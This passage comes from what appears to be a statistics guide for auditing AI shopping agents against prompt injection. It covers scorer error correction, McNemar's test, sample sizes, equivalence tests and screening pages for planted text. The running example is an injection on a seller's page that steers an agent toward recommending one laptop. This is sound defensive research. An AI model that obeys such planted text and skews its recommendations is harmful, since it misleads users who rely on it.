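The scorers agreed well on whether a reply mentioned something, less well on emphasis, and poorly on concealment, a kind of omission. The same model must therefore score both arms, because switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini between them would create an apparent 24-point shift in sponsored recommendations even if the replies hadn't changed. Even with one scorer throughout, the measured size of an effect depends on which scorer is used. Asking for the table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations under every scorer, but the drop was about 46 points with GPT-4o and 69 with GPT-4o-mini.

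High agreement between scorers doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two scorers can make the same mistake, especially when the scorer is the same model as the agent. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers from 0 to 1. When an attack had succeeded, the models rated their answers 0.61 on average, while a separate model rated them 0.30. When an attack had failed, the ratings were 0.80 and 0.75, respectively. A model misled by a false claim is apparently also bad at detecting it in its own answer.

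### How scoring errors shrink a shift

Even a blinded scorer makes mistakes. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of answers recommending the target that it marks correctly, and its specificity $c$ is the share of the other answers that it marks correctly. If the true recommendation rate in an arm is $\pi$, the observed rate $p$ includes both correct detections and false alarms, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show:

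$$p = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi) = (s+c-1)\pi + (1-c)$$

When $s$ and $c$ are the same in both arms, the last term cancels in the subtraction:

$$p_{\text{injected}} - p_{\text{neutral}} = (s+c-1)(\pi_{\text{injected}} - \pi_{\text{neutral}})$$

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, the multiplier is 0.75, so a true shift of 8 points appears as 6. True rates of 30% and 38%, for example, appear as 37.5% and 43.5%, which are both too high.

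Published scorers vary widely by this standard. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model that matched reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that monitored a company's transaction agents detected about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people had found. Its specificity is unknown, so the table uses the best case. For the EY search, the table uses the corrected search as the ground truth.

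| Scorer | Sensitivity | Specificity | How a true 8-point shift would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | 0.87 | 0.97 | 6.7 points |
| Example above | 0.90 | 0.85 | 6.0 points |
| Original search for EY | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.0 points |
| *Catching One in Five* | about 0.2 | at most 1 | at most 1.6 points |

Unequal errors are more dangerous because they can create a false shift. Suppose the injection leaves the true recommendation rate at 30% but makes the agent describe the Alder more enthusiastically. The scorer now mistakes 25% of the non-recommendations for recommendations, up from 15%, so the observed rate rises 7 points, from 37.5% to 44.5%. Placebo pairs would not reveal this problem because neither run contains the injected text that causes it.

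Unequal scoring errors can reverse a result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two scoring models to compare the accuracy of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores put it about 12 points behind because both scorers were much worse at judging its answers. The two arms of an audit use the same agent, so the scorer's errors are probably more similar across them, but the evaluator should check this.

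To do so, people label a random sample of answers from each arm, and the evaluator estimates $s$ and $c$ separately for the two arms. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for scoring models, then recovers the true rate:

$$\pi = \frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

For the injected arm in the first example, $(0.435 + 0.85 - 1)/0.75 = 0.38$, which is correct. However, dividing by 0.75 makes the margin of error a third larger, and estimating $s$ and $c$ adds more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues calculate that a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 needs about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points for a single observed rate of 30%.

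The correction doesn't work for a very poor scorer. In one batch, the monitor in *Catching One in Five* flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects, so the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less. Using one correction for both models in Fiedler's biology test increased the error and put Gemma 22 to 33 points behind. Fiedler advises reporting $s$, $c$ and $s+c-1$ with confidence intervals, along with the difference in $s+c-1$ between the things compared, and weakening the claim when these values are poor.

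### Testing for any difference at all

The measures described so far each test for a change the evaluator anticipated. An injection might have a different effect, such as making the agent urge the user to buy today. A broad test checks whether the two sets of answers differ in any way.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe one. For an audit, it would work like this:

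1. Collect the same number of answers from each arm.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar each pair of answers is.
3. Measure how far the similarities between arms differ from those within the neutral arm.
4. Shuffle the arm labels many times and recalculate the result each time. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

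Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 a medical question with and without an instruction to play a role, then compared embeddings of the answers. They detected a change when the model played a comedian but not when it played a doctor. The test would react just as readily to an injection that only made the agent chattier as to one that changed its recommendation. It could also miss an important change, because swapping one laptop's name for another in a 400-word answer may barely alter the embedding. The result also depends on which embedding the evaluator uses, and it doesn't show whether a change favored the Alder or counted against it.

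Broad tests need placebo checks too. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes in a model from statistical features of its text, first split each model's output in half and confirmed that the test found no difference between the halves.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also describes the difference. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. Another then scores new answers by how well they fit the description, without being told which set each came from. The new answers come from different prompts, so a difference that appeared only in the first batch by chance is unlikely to pass. The researchers tested the method by secretly giving a model one of 36 personas. In every trial, at least one validated description identified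 the persona, but on average only 65% of the prompt groups produced a description that did. Most of the other groups produced descriptions of a real but vaguer difference.

An evaluator could use this method to find candidates for the list of outcomes and then measure them in a fresh set of runs. For the main verdict, one outcome fixed in advance is better. An 8-point rise in the first-choice rate shows what changed and in whose favour, whereas a significant result on a broad test might only mean that the agent uses more bullet points.

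### Correcting for several outcomes

The laptop audit now has seven outcomes: the six in the first table and the omission measure $D$. Suppose the injection has no effect and the evaluator tests each outcome at the 5% level. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%. The chance is usually lower when outcomes overlap, as first choice and top two do, but it is still well above 5%. Testing many pages also raises the chance of a false alarm.

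The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with seven tests each p-value has to be below 0.0071. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real shifts harder to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Pope and colleagues use, is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those the evaluator reports. Suppose the seven p-values, in order, are 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.041, 0.18, 0.35 and 0.60. The evaluator compares the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 2 × 0.05/7, and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one below its threshold. The first three results pass, but only the first would pass under Bonferroni.

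The evaluator can avoid this penalty for the most important question by naming a primary outcome, such as first choice, before the runs and testing it alone at the 5% level. The correction then applies only to the other six outcomes.

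## How many paired runs are needed

Suppose the laptop audit uses first choice as its primary outcome and covers 250 shopping tasks, each with one neutral run and one injected run. The results below are invented.

| | Injected run picks the Alder | Injected run picks another laptop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral run picks the Alder | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Neutral run picks another laptop | 35 | 140 | 175 |
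| Total | 95 | 155 | 250 |

The Alder wins 30% of the neutral runs and 38% of the injected runs, a shift of 8 points. The evaluator needs to know whether chance could have produced this shift and, before starting, how many pairs to run.

### McNemar's test

In 200 of the 250 pairs, both runs gave the same outcome, so those pairs don't favour either arm. The other 50 are discordant. If the injection had no effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either arm, and the split would be close to 25–25. The actual split is 35–15.

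McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the injected run picks the target and $c$ is the number in which only the neutral run does, the statistic is

$$Q = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Without a real effect, $Q$ exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Here $Q$ is $20^2/50 = 8.0$, and chance would produce a value at least that large about 0.5% of the time. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, a manual page for a statistics program, explains that this test is equivalent to testing a single proportion, here whether 35 out of 50 differs from half. With few discordant pairs, the evaluator can use exact coin-flip probabilities instead.

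The 200 concordant pairs affect the size of the shift but not $Q$. A 35–15 split among 2,500 pairs would be just as significant, but the shift would be only 0.8 percentage points.

The same calculation applies to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés. White applicants received more callbacks at 111 employers and fewer at 46, so $Q = 65^2/157 \approx 27$. Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a million studies, even though nearly nine employers in ten treated the two groups alike.

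### From the shift to the number of pairs

Score each pair +1 if only the injected run picks the target, −1 if only the neutral run does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the shift $\delta$. If $\psi$ is the share of discordant pairs, the standard error of that average over $n$ pairs is $\sqrt{(\psi-\delta^2)/n}$, or $\sqrt{\psi/n}$ if there is no shift. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the audit needs

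$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.842\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right]^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a shift of size $\delta$.

| Share of discordant pairs | Pairs for a 3-point shift | 5-point shift | 8-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 312 | 121 |
| 20% | 1,743 | 626 | 243 |
| 40% | 3,488 | 1,254 | 489 |

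Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, and doubling the discordant share doubles that number. The 3-point column matters because the instruction alone caused a 3-point shift in the earlier laptop example.

An unpaired test, which compares two groups of runs, needs about 1,375 runs per arm to tell 30% from 35%. Pairing cuts the total from 2,750 runs to 624 if 10% of pairs are discordant, but only to 2,508 if 40% are.

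The saving depends on how strongly the two outcomes in a pair are correlated. SAS gives a formula that converts this correlation, $\phi$, into the discordant share. For rates of 30% and 35%, it works out as

$$\psi \approx 0.44 - 0.44\phi$$

A 10% discordant share requires a correlation of about 0.78 between the two runs, while a 40% share requires only about 0.09. If the evaluator resets the agent properly, the runs have little in common except the task. They usually agree if the Alder is an obvious choice in some tasks and a hopeless one in others. But if the Alder has a 30% chance in every task, the neutral run doesn't help predict the injected run. The discordant share is then 44%, and the audit needs about 1,380 pairs, which is no improvement on the unpaired design. An audit that repeats a single task always has this problem, because all the variation within each arm is sampling noise.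 Running the arms side by side still protects such an audit against silent model updates.

Placebo pairs give a first estimate of the discordant share. In the experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the neutral arms implied that about 5% to 17% of placebo pairs would disagree, depending on the environment. An injection that works adds more discordant pairs. If 10% of placebo pairs disagree and the injection switches another 5% of tasks to the target, the discordant share is 15%, and the evaluator needs 469 pairs instead of the 312 needed at 10%.

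### What audits of employers show

Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) warned about this dependence on the discordant share, which is hard to know in advance, in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*. They illustrated it with their own audit, in which two testers applied to each of 300 employers and only one of the testers reported a misdemeanour arrest.

The testers without a record received callbacks from 33% of employers and those with a record from 29%. Of the 300 employers, 39 called only the tester without a record and 27 called only the tester with one. McNemar's statistic is therefore $12^2/66 \approx 2.2$, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 22% of pairs discordant, 300 employers would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7.6 points, nearly twice the one observed. An 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap would take about 1,080 employers.

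*To Match or Not to Match?* (2018), a later chapter by the same three researchers, calculates how many pairs would give a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. A study would need 603 pairs if 15% of them disagreed, 1,035 if 25% did, and 2,305 if 55% did. An unpaired study would never need more than 2,100 applicants per group. (The chapter's text describes the 2,305 case as 55% agreement, but the number fits 55% disagreement.) The researchers conclude that pairing is usually more efficient when more than half of the pairs agree, with exceptions when callbacks are very rare or very common.

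Pairing reduces the required sample only if the two outcomes in a pair are positively correlated, meaning they agree more often than independent outcomes would. With callback rates of 10% and 15%, independent outcomes would already agree 78% of the time, so 75% agreement would be a reason not to pair. If the evaluator resets the agent before each run, the correlation should rarely be negative, so pairing may not reduce the sample much but is unlikely to increase it.

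Vuolo and colleagues recommend filling in the expected two-by-two table before the study begins, in several versions that give upper and lower bounds. The numbers can come from earlier studies or, preferably, a small pilot. But a pilot leaves a lot of uncertainty. If six of 30 pilot pairs are discordant, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 37%, and detecting a 5-point shift could require anywhere from 312 to 1,160 pairs. It is safer to plan for a discordant share near the top of the range.

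An audit that varies several features at once needs its own sample-size calculation. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, 2025) extends the methods to such designs. Suppose an evaluator tests every combination of the seller's praise and the seller's instruction, each present or absent, which gives four arms. To test whether the instruction works better alongside the praise, the evaluator compares the instruction's effect when the praise is present with its effect when the praise is absent. With the same total number of runs, this comparison has twice the standard error of the instruction's average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many runs.

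### More tasks or more repeats

The table at the start of this section has one pair per task. An evaluator who has only 50 tasks might run 20 pairs on each, for a total of 1,000. These provide less information than 1,000 pairs from 1,000 tasks, because the injection may work well in some tasks and badly in others.

With $K$ tasks and $m$ repeats per arm, the variance of the estimated average shift is approximately

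$$\frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{K} + \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{Km}$$

Here $\sigma_\tau$ is the standard deviation of the injection's true effect across tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of a single run's outcome within a task. Using more tasks shrinks both terms, while using more runs per task shrinks only the second.

Suppose $\sigma_\tau = 0.15$, so the effect typically differs from its average by 15 points, and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, which corresponds to a 30% chance of picking the Alder in each task. The last column gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true shift the audit would find 80% of the time and equals about 2.8 standard errors.

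| Tasks | Repeats per arm | Total runs | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 0.094 | 26 points |
| 50 | 5 | 500 | 0.046 | 13 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.030 | 8 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.021 | 6 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.023 | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.021 | 6 points |

An audit of 50 tasks would not reliably detect a 5-point average shift, no matter how many times each task was repeated. Two thousand runs spread over 1,000 tasks are as informative as unlimited runs of 50 tasks.

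Good tasks take time to write, however. If a new task costs as much as $r$ extra pairs, the most efficient number of repeats is

$$m = \sqrt{r \times \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_\tau^2}}$$

In this example, that is about four repeats if a task costs as much as one pair, and about 14 if it costs as much as ten pairs. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) uses simulation to study the same trade-off in human-rated evaluations, where the budget can go towards more items or more ratings of each.

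### False confidence from repeats

An evaluator who treats the 1,000 pairs from 50 tasks as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.021 instead of the correct 0.030. If the injection helps the Alder in some tasks and hurts it in others, with an average effect of zero, the evaluator would report a significant average shift about 16% of the time instead of 5%. With 100 repeats per task, this false alarm rate would rise to about 42%, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking as repeats are added while the true one levels off.

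Social scientists have the same problem when they send several résumés to one employer. In *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies* (2018), Lahey and Beasley multiply the required sample by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of résumés per employer and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses from the same employer. The correction also works for an audit if each pair's score counts as one observation. In the 50-task example, $\rho$ is only about 0.05, but 20 repeats still give a factor of nearly 2, so the 1,000 pairs are worth about 509 independent ones.

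The simplest remedy is to average the repeats within each task and analyse the 50 averages as 50 observations. Their spread includes both the sampling noise and the variation between tasks, so the standard error is correct.

Whether to count the variation between tasks depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. An audit can likewise estimate the shift on its own 50 tasks or on shopping tasks in general. With 20 repeats, the standard error is 0.020 for the audit's own tasks and 0.030 for shopping tasks in general. A company that checks the 50 requests its customers make most often may only need the estimate for those requests, but supporting a claim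 that an agent is vulnerable to a kind of injection requires the general estimate.

### Mixed models and simulated power

Keller and colleagues demonstrate generalised linear mixed models, a type of regression that separates variation between questions from variation within them. For a paired audit, such a model could be

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha + u_i + (\beta + v_i)x$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that the agent picks the target in task $i$, and $x$ is 1 for injected runs and 0 for neutral ones. The term $u_i$ allows the target to be a stronger option in some tasks than in others, and $v_i$ allows the injection to work better in some tasks than in others. Leaving out $v_i$ would bring back the false confidence, because the model would then assume that the injection has the same effect, on this scale, in every task.

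The researchers tested the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks. It often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it required more assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows why the split matters with an example in which a set of models averaged about 83% on two kinds of reasoning problem. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent when repeating the same question but varied more between questions. On problems about whether an argument is valid, they varied more when repeating the same question than between questions. An audit whose results resembled the table problems would benefit from more tasks, while one whose results resembled the logic problems would gain more from repeats.

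No simple formula gives the power of a mixed model, so evaluators estimate it by simulation:

1. Choose values for the baseline rate, the shift and both kinds of variation, ideally from a pilot.
2. Generate an artificial audit with the planned number of tasks and repeats.
3. Analyse it exactly as the real audit will be analysed.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count the significant results. Their share is the power.

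Rerunning the simulation with an average shift of zero shows whether the planned analysis keeps false alarms near 5%. Żatuchin, whose Dice Roll protocol supplied the share-of-slots measure, says the NIST report recommends using mixed models and estimating power by simulation. NIST's summary recommends that evaluators state their statistical model and assumptions, and calls mixed models one promising approach, but does not discuss power.

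### How many runs the Dice Roll protocol recommends

Published studies that repeat a question about brands have used between 5 and 40 runs, a number usually based on budget or intuition. Żatuchin simulated the simplest audit, with one model, one question and two conditions, and compared the number of brands in each answer. With five runs per condition, a standard rank test had a power of only 0.15 to 0.19 to detect a "large" effect. Reaching a power of 0.8 took 15 to 25 runs. With three runs per condition, the test can never give a significant result, however different the answers are.

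The label "large" is misleading for a recommendation audit. Żatuchin measures effects with Cliff's $\delta$, the chance that a random answer from one condition scores higher than a random answer from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. For a yes-or-no outcome, $\delta$ is the difference between the two rates. A "large" effect, 0.474, is therefore a shift of 47 percentage points, and a "small" one, 0.147, is a shift of 15 points. The 8-point shift in the laptop example is about half the size of a "small" effect, and detecting it on a single task takes about 550 runs per arm.

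These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version recommended fixed tiers, such as 5 to 7 runs for exploratory work and 15 to 20 for rigorous work. Żatuchin explains in the correction notice that the reliability figures behind the tiers matched the output of a synthetic data generator, which had replaced the real study data in the analysis notebook. Some other results came from a field that counted the word "Research" in each answer instead of brands. The corrected version withdraws the tiers and replaces power figures that no code in the project could reproduce.

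It recommends a pilot of about ten runs per question instead of the tiers. The number of runs needed for a reliable measurement is then four times the variance within questions divided by the variance between them. One run was enough for 250 different questions about brands. For five versions of one gift question, the estimate was 56 runs, but the data were too sparse to settle on a number.

This rule can easily mislead an evaluator planning a paired audit. It gives the number of runs needed to tell questions apart, which is easy when one question naturally brings up many more brands than another. Detecting a small change in the answers to the same question is much harder, so Żatuchin advises planning for that separately.

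Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses the protocol in a commercial product, and his research group collected all five of the brand datasets. He also tested the statistics on three datasets from other teams. One contains ChatGPT's answers to 62 political questions, asked 100 times under several personas. In that dataset, the median power for large effects was 0.43 with five runs and reached 0.8 with ten. This supports the warning about five runs, but none of the outside datasets was about brands.

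Cost is seldom a good reason to stop at five runs. At Żatuchin's assumed price of half a cent per call, 1,254 pairs of runs with one call per run would cost about $12.50. An agent that browses makes many calls per run, so each run costs proportionally more.

### What a null result supports

Suppose the 250-pair audit finds 28 discordant pairs in the Alder's favour and 22 against. The estimated shift is 2.4 points and $Q$ is 0.72, so the result isn't significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.1 to 7.9 points. The audit can't rule out a shift nearly as large as the one in the original example, so it would be wrong to report that the agent "resisted the injection".

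With 20% of pairs discordant, the minimum detectable effect of this audit is 7.9 points, and the audit has about a 42% chance of detecting a true shift of 5 points. Programs such as Stata's *power pairedproportions* calculate the minimum detectable effect from the number of pairs and the discordant share. An evaluator should publish it with any null result, along with the confidence interval, which shows which effect sizes the data rule out.

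If a small audit finds a significant shift, it probably also overstates the size of that shift. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide from a network of social scientists, gives this warning about underpowered studies. In the 250-pair audit, an estimate has to exceed about 5.5 points to be significant, so if the true shift is 5 points, every significant estimate in the right direction will be too high.

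To support a claim that an injection has little effect, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the evaluator assumes that the shift is at least as large as some margin and looks for evidence against that assumption. At the 5% level, the test passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. The interval for the null result above runs from −2.2 to 7.0 points, so the audit fails a test with a 5-point margin and establishes neither a shift nor its absence.

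Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, used this approach at a Canadian cancer registry to show that language models sorted pathology reports about as well as human experts, who did not know how the models had classified each report. They set a margin of 2 percentage points in advance, assumed 98% accuracy and aimed for 97.5% power, which required 1,506 reports. They used a formula for separate samples, although the experts and models judged the same reports, so a paired calculation might have required fewer.

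Gondara and colleagues write that equivalence trials typically need smaller samples than trials that look for a difference, but this depends on the margin. If 20% of pairs are discordant and the injection has no effect, an equivalence trial with a 5-point margin needs about 685 pairs for an 80% chance of passing, slightly more than the 626 needed to detect a 5-point shift. With a 2-point margin, it needs about 4,280 pairs.

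The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any null result would pass if the margin were wide enough. The margin should reflect how much harm a shift could do. A 2-point shift may not matter for an agent that a hundred people use, but across a million laptop recommendations it would change 20,000 of them. *Power to Detect What?*, a paper on sample sizes in social psychology, similarly advises researchers studying new questions to plan around effects large enough to justify other people spending money to apply or study them.

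### Stopping early

Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they become significant raises the chance of a false alarm. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the planned pairs, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm, and more checks raise it further.

Lahey and Beasley recommend checking the data during a study for mechanical faults, such as unbalanced materials or an unusually low response rate, but warn against major changes in response to the results. In an audit, the evaluator can safely check that the runs finish and that the injected text reaches the page, without comparing recommendations between the arms.

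An evaluator who wants the option of stopping early has to include the stopping rule in the plan from the start. One choice is to test five times at a stricter level of about 1.6%, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming rule instead uses a threshold that is very hard to meet at first and loosens with each test, reaching about 4.1% on the fifth. It adds only about 3% to the maximum number of pairs.

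Another method lets the evaluator check the results after every pair. Suppose the evaluator expects 70% of discordant pairs to favour the injected arm. A score starts at 1. Each discordant pair that favours the injected arm multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each one that favours the neutral arm multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Concordant pairs leave it unchanged. A second score, which also starts at 1, swaps the two multipliers to catch injections that backfire. If the injection has no average effect, the chance that either score ever reaches 40 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator looks.

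With the 35–15 split from the first table, the first score ends at about 61, so the audit would have stopped by then. If the evaluator's guess of 70% is right and a fifth of pairs are discordant, the audit stops after roughly 225 pairs on average, compared with 243 for the fixed design, although some audits can take much longer. The method assumes independent pairs, so it suits audits that run one pair per task or make a claim about a single task. The plan also needs a maximum number of pairs, because without a real shift the scores may never reach 40. If the audit reaches this maximum without a score reaching 40, the result is null, and the evaluator should report the range of shifts that the data do not rule out.

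## Tracing a shift to a particular source

In the audits described so far, the evaluator planted the injection and knew which page carried it, so comparing the injected text with neutral text shows how susceptible the agent is. When somebody else may have planted an injection, the investigator doesn't know which page, if any, carries it. Suppose an agent reads 20 pages before recommending the Alder, and the user suspects that one of them steered it. The investigator has to test each page separately, by comparing many runs that include it with many runs in which it is missing or neutrally rewritten. Knowing that the agent follows planted injections helps little, because all 20 pages may be free of injections.

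If the investigator has saved the pages, the 20 comparisons can share one arm in which every page is intact, for a total of 21 arms. An unusually high rate in the shared arm would make all 20 pages look suspicious, so that arm needs more runs than the others. The most efficient split gives it about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times as many runs as each other arm.

A cheaper method uses the model's own probabilities. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes leave-one-out attribution, which measures the influence of source $s_i$ on a response $R$ as

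$$\log p(R \mid \text{all sources}) - \log p(R \mid \text{all sources except } s_i)$$

This takes one pass of the model per source, plus one with everything present, instead of hundreds of sampled runs. However, it requires access to the probabilities and scores only one fixed response. If a page influenced the answer by changing what the agent searched for, the score would not reflect that effect.

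Either method produces many noisy comparisons, from which the investigator must judge whether one particular page shifted the recommendations. Economists have faced the same problem when testing individual employers for discrimination.

### From a labour market to one employer

Bertrand and Mullainathan showed that employers favoured white names on average, but a regulator has to decide which employers to investigate. In *Reasonable Doubt* (2020; published in *Econometrica* in 2021), Kline and Walters worked out how to use résumé studies to make that decision. They treated each job as a small experiment. Job $j$ has a fixed probability $p_w$ of calling back an applicant with a white name and $p_b$ of calling back one with a black name, and it discriminates if the two differ.

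The method assumes that an employer decides on each application independently. Kline and Walters tested this assumption on two sets of data. In one, the names on the other applications to the same job had no detectable effect on an applicant's chance of a callback. In the other, callbacks were no more likely early in the sequence of applications than late.

Four applications say little about one job, but thousands of jobs reveal how much discrimination varies. If a job receives two applications of each kind, the variance of the gap is

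$$\mathrm{Var}(p_b - p_w) = E[p_b^2] + E[p_w^2] - 2E[p_b p_w] - (E[p_b - p_w])^2$$

Every term can be estimated from the data. For example, $E[p_w^2]$ is the share of jobs that call back both white applicants, and $E[p_b p_w]$ is the chance that a job calls back both members of a mixed pair.

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, the average gap was 3.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points across jobs. Discrimination was slight at most jobs and heavy at a few. In a study of men and women in Mexico City, the average gap was about 2.5 points in favour of women, with a standard deviation of 17.9. At least 19% of those jobs showed discrimination against men and at least 9% against women, so the average combined effects in opposite directions.

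The next step is to combine a job's own record with what the other jobs show. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, an earlier version of the paper, give an example from Bertrand and Mullainathan's data. A job calls back two of its four applicants, and both have white names. If the job doesn't discriminate, the chance that both callbacks go to white applicants is 1/6. Among all jobs that made two callbacks, at most 56% were innocent, and 34% called only the two white applicants. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this job is innocent is at most

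$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{0.56}{0.34} \approx 0.27$$

To study larger experiments, Kline and Walters fitted a model with two types of employer to data from a later study of 2,305 jobs for new graduates. They estimated that 17% of employers discriminated against black applicants, and that at those employers a white applicant's odds of a callback were more than 50 times as high. In this model, an employer that calls back both white applicants and neither black applicant has a 62% probability of discriminating. A method with fewer assumptions gives a lower bound of 85% for the same data. The gap suggests that a verdict on one employer depends heavily on how the researcher estimates the spread.

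Four applications per job are rarely enough for a confident accusation. With five white and five black applicants per job, a regulator who investigated every job with at least an 80% probability of discriminating would catch about 7.5% of the discriminators and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2% of the others. Among 1,000 jobs, the regulator would correctly identify about 13 of the 170 discriminators and wrongly accuse at most two of the other 830 employers, so most accusations would be right. Sending weaker white applicants and stronger black ones would raise the detection rate to about 10%.

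These error rates assume the regulator knows how discrimination varies across employers. Kline and Walters also considered a regulator who knows only what the experiment can establish and prepares for the worst case. That regulator would investigate only slightly fewer jobs.

### What changes when repeats are cheap

Kline and Walters note that sending an employer hundreds of applications would probably overwhelm it and break the assumption that its decisions are independent. An auditor can test an agent that many times without this problem, so the evidence about one page can outweigh the starting assumption about how common injections are.

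Suppose every injection raises the Alder's rate from 30% to 38%, clean pages have no effect, and the investigator observes a difference of exactly 8 points on one task. The table shows the probability that the page carries an injection.

| Runs per arm | If 2% of pages carry an injection | If 17% do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 17% |
| 100 | 4% | 30% |
| 500 | 42% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 99.6% |

Five runs per arm are almost useless here because an 8-point shift is too small to show reliably in so few runs. Five applications of each kind did expose some employers, but those employers discriminated so strongly that a handful of callbacks could reveal it. With 1,000 runs per arm, the starting assumption hardly matters.

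Many repeats also let auditors estimate the whole distribution of effects across pages. Kline and Walters had few applications per job, so their data fit many different distributions and they could often calculate only bounds.

However, counting any detectable effect as evidence against a page works for ten applications but not for 10,000 runs. Almost any page about laptops changes the Alder's chances slightly, and a large enough test will detect the change. The investigator should therefore choose a minimum size that matters, such as 3 percentage points, and test whether the page's effect exceeds it. Even then, the measured effect could come from a confound, which extra runs don't remove.

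### Screening 1,000 pages

Now suppose a company wants to check 1,000 pages that its agents read last month, and 20 of them contain an injection. It tests each page at the 5% level with 80% power. The test flags about 16 of the 20 injected pages and about 49 (5%) of the 980 clean ones, so about three quarters of the flagged pages are clean.

A stricter test does much better. The run counts below are for the same 8-point shift on one task per page.

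| Test | Injected pages flagged | Clean pages flagged | Flags that are correct | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level, 80% power | 16 | 49 | 25% | 1.1 million |
| 0.1% level, 60% power | 12 | 1 | 92% | 1.7 million |
| 5% level, then a fresh 5% test of flagged pages | 13 | 2 | 84% | 1.2 million |

The 0.1% test misses four more injected pages but wrongly flags 48 fewer clean ones. It also needs about 870 runs per arm instead of 550, because its power with 550 runs would be about 31%. Retesting takes fewer runs overall because only 65 pages need a second test. The second test must use new runs, since the first set contains the chance results that got clean pages flagged.

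In all of these tests, the significance level limits the share of clean pages that the company flags. Someone whose page is on the list will care more about the share of flagged pages that are clean. The expected value of that share is the false discovery rate. If $\alpha$ is the significance level and $\pi_0$ is the share of pages that are clean, it is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha\pi_0}{\alpha\pi_0 + \text{power} \times (1-\pi_0)}$$

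This fraction approaches 1 as $\pi_0$ approaches 1. Kline and Walters use the same reasoning to show that when nearly all employers are innocent, most accusations based on ordinary significance tests are false.

The company doesn't know $\pi_0$ in advance, but it can still control the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, used earlier to correct for several outcomes. With a limit of 10% and 870 runs per arm, the p-value cutoff would typically be near 0.14%, and the company would flag about 13 injected pages and one clean one. With a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, it would flag only about six injected pages. If 200 of the 1,000 pages carried an injection, the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff would automatically rise to about 1.9%.

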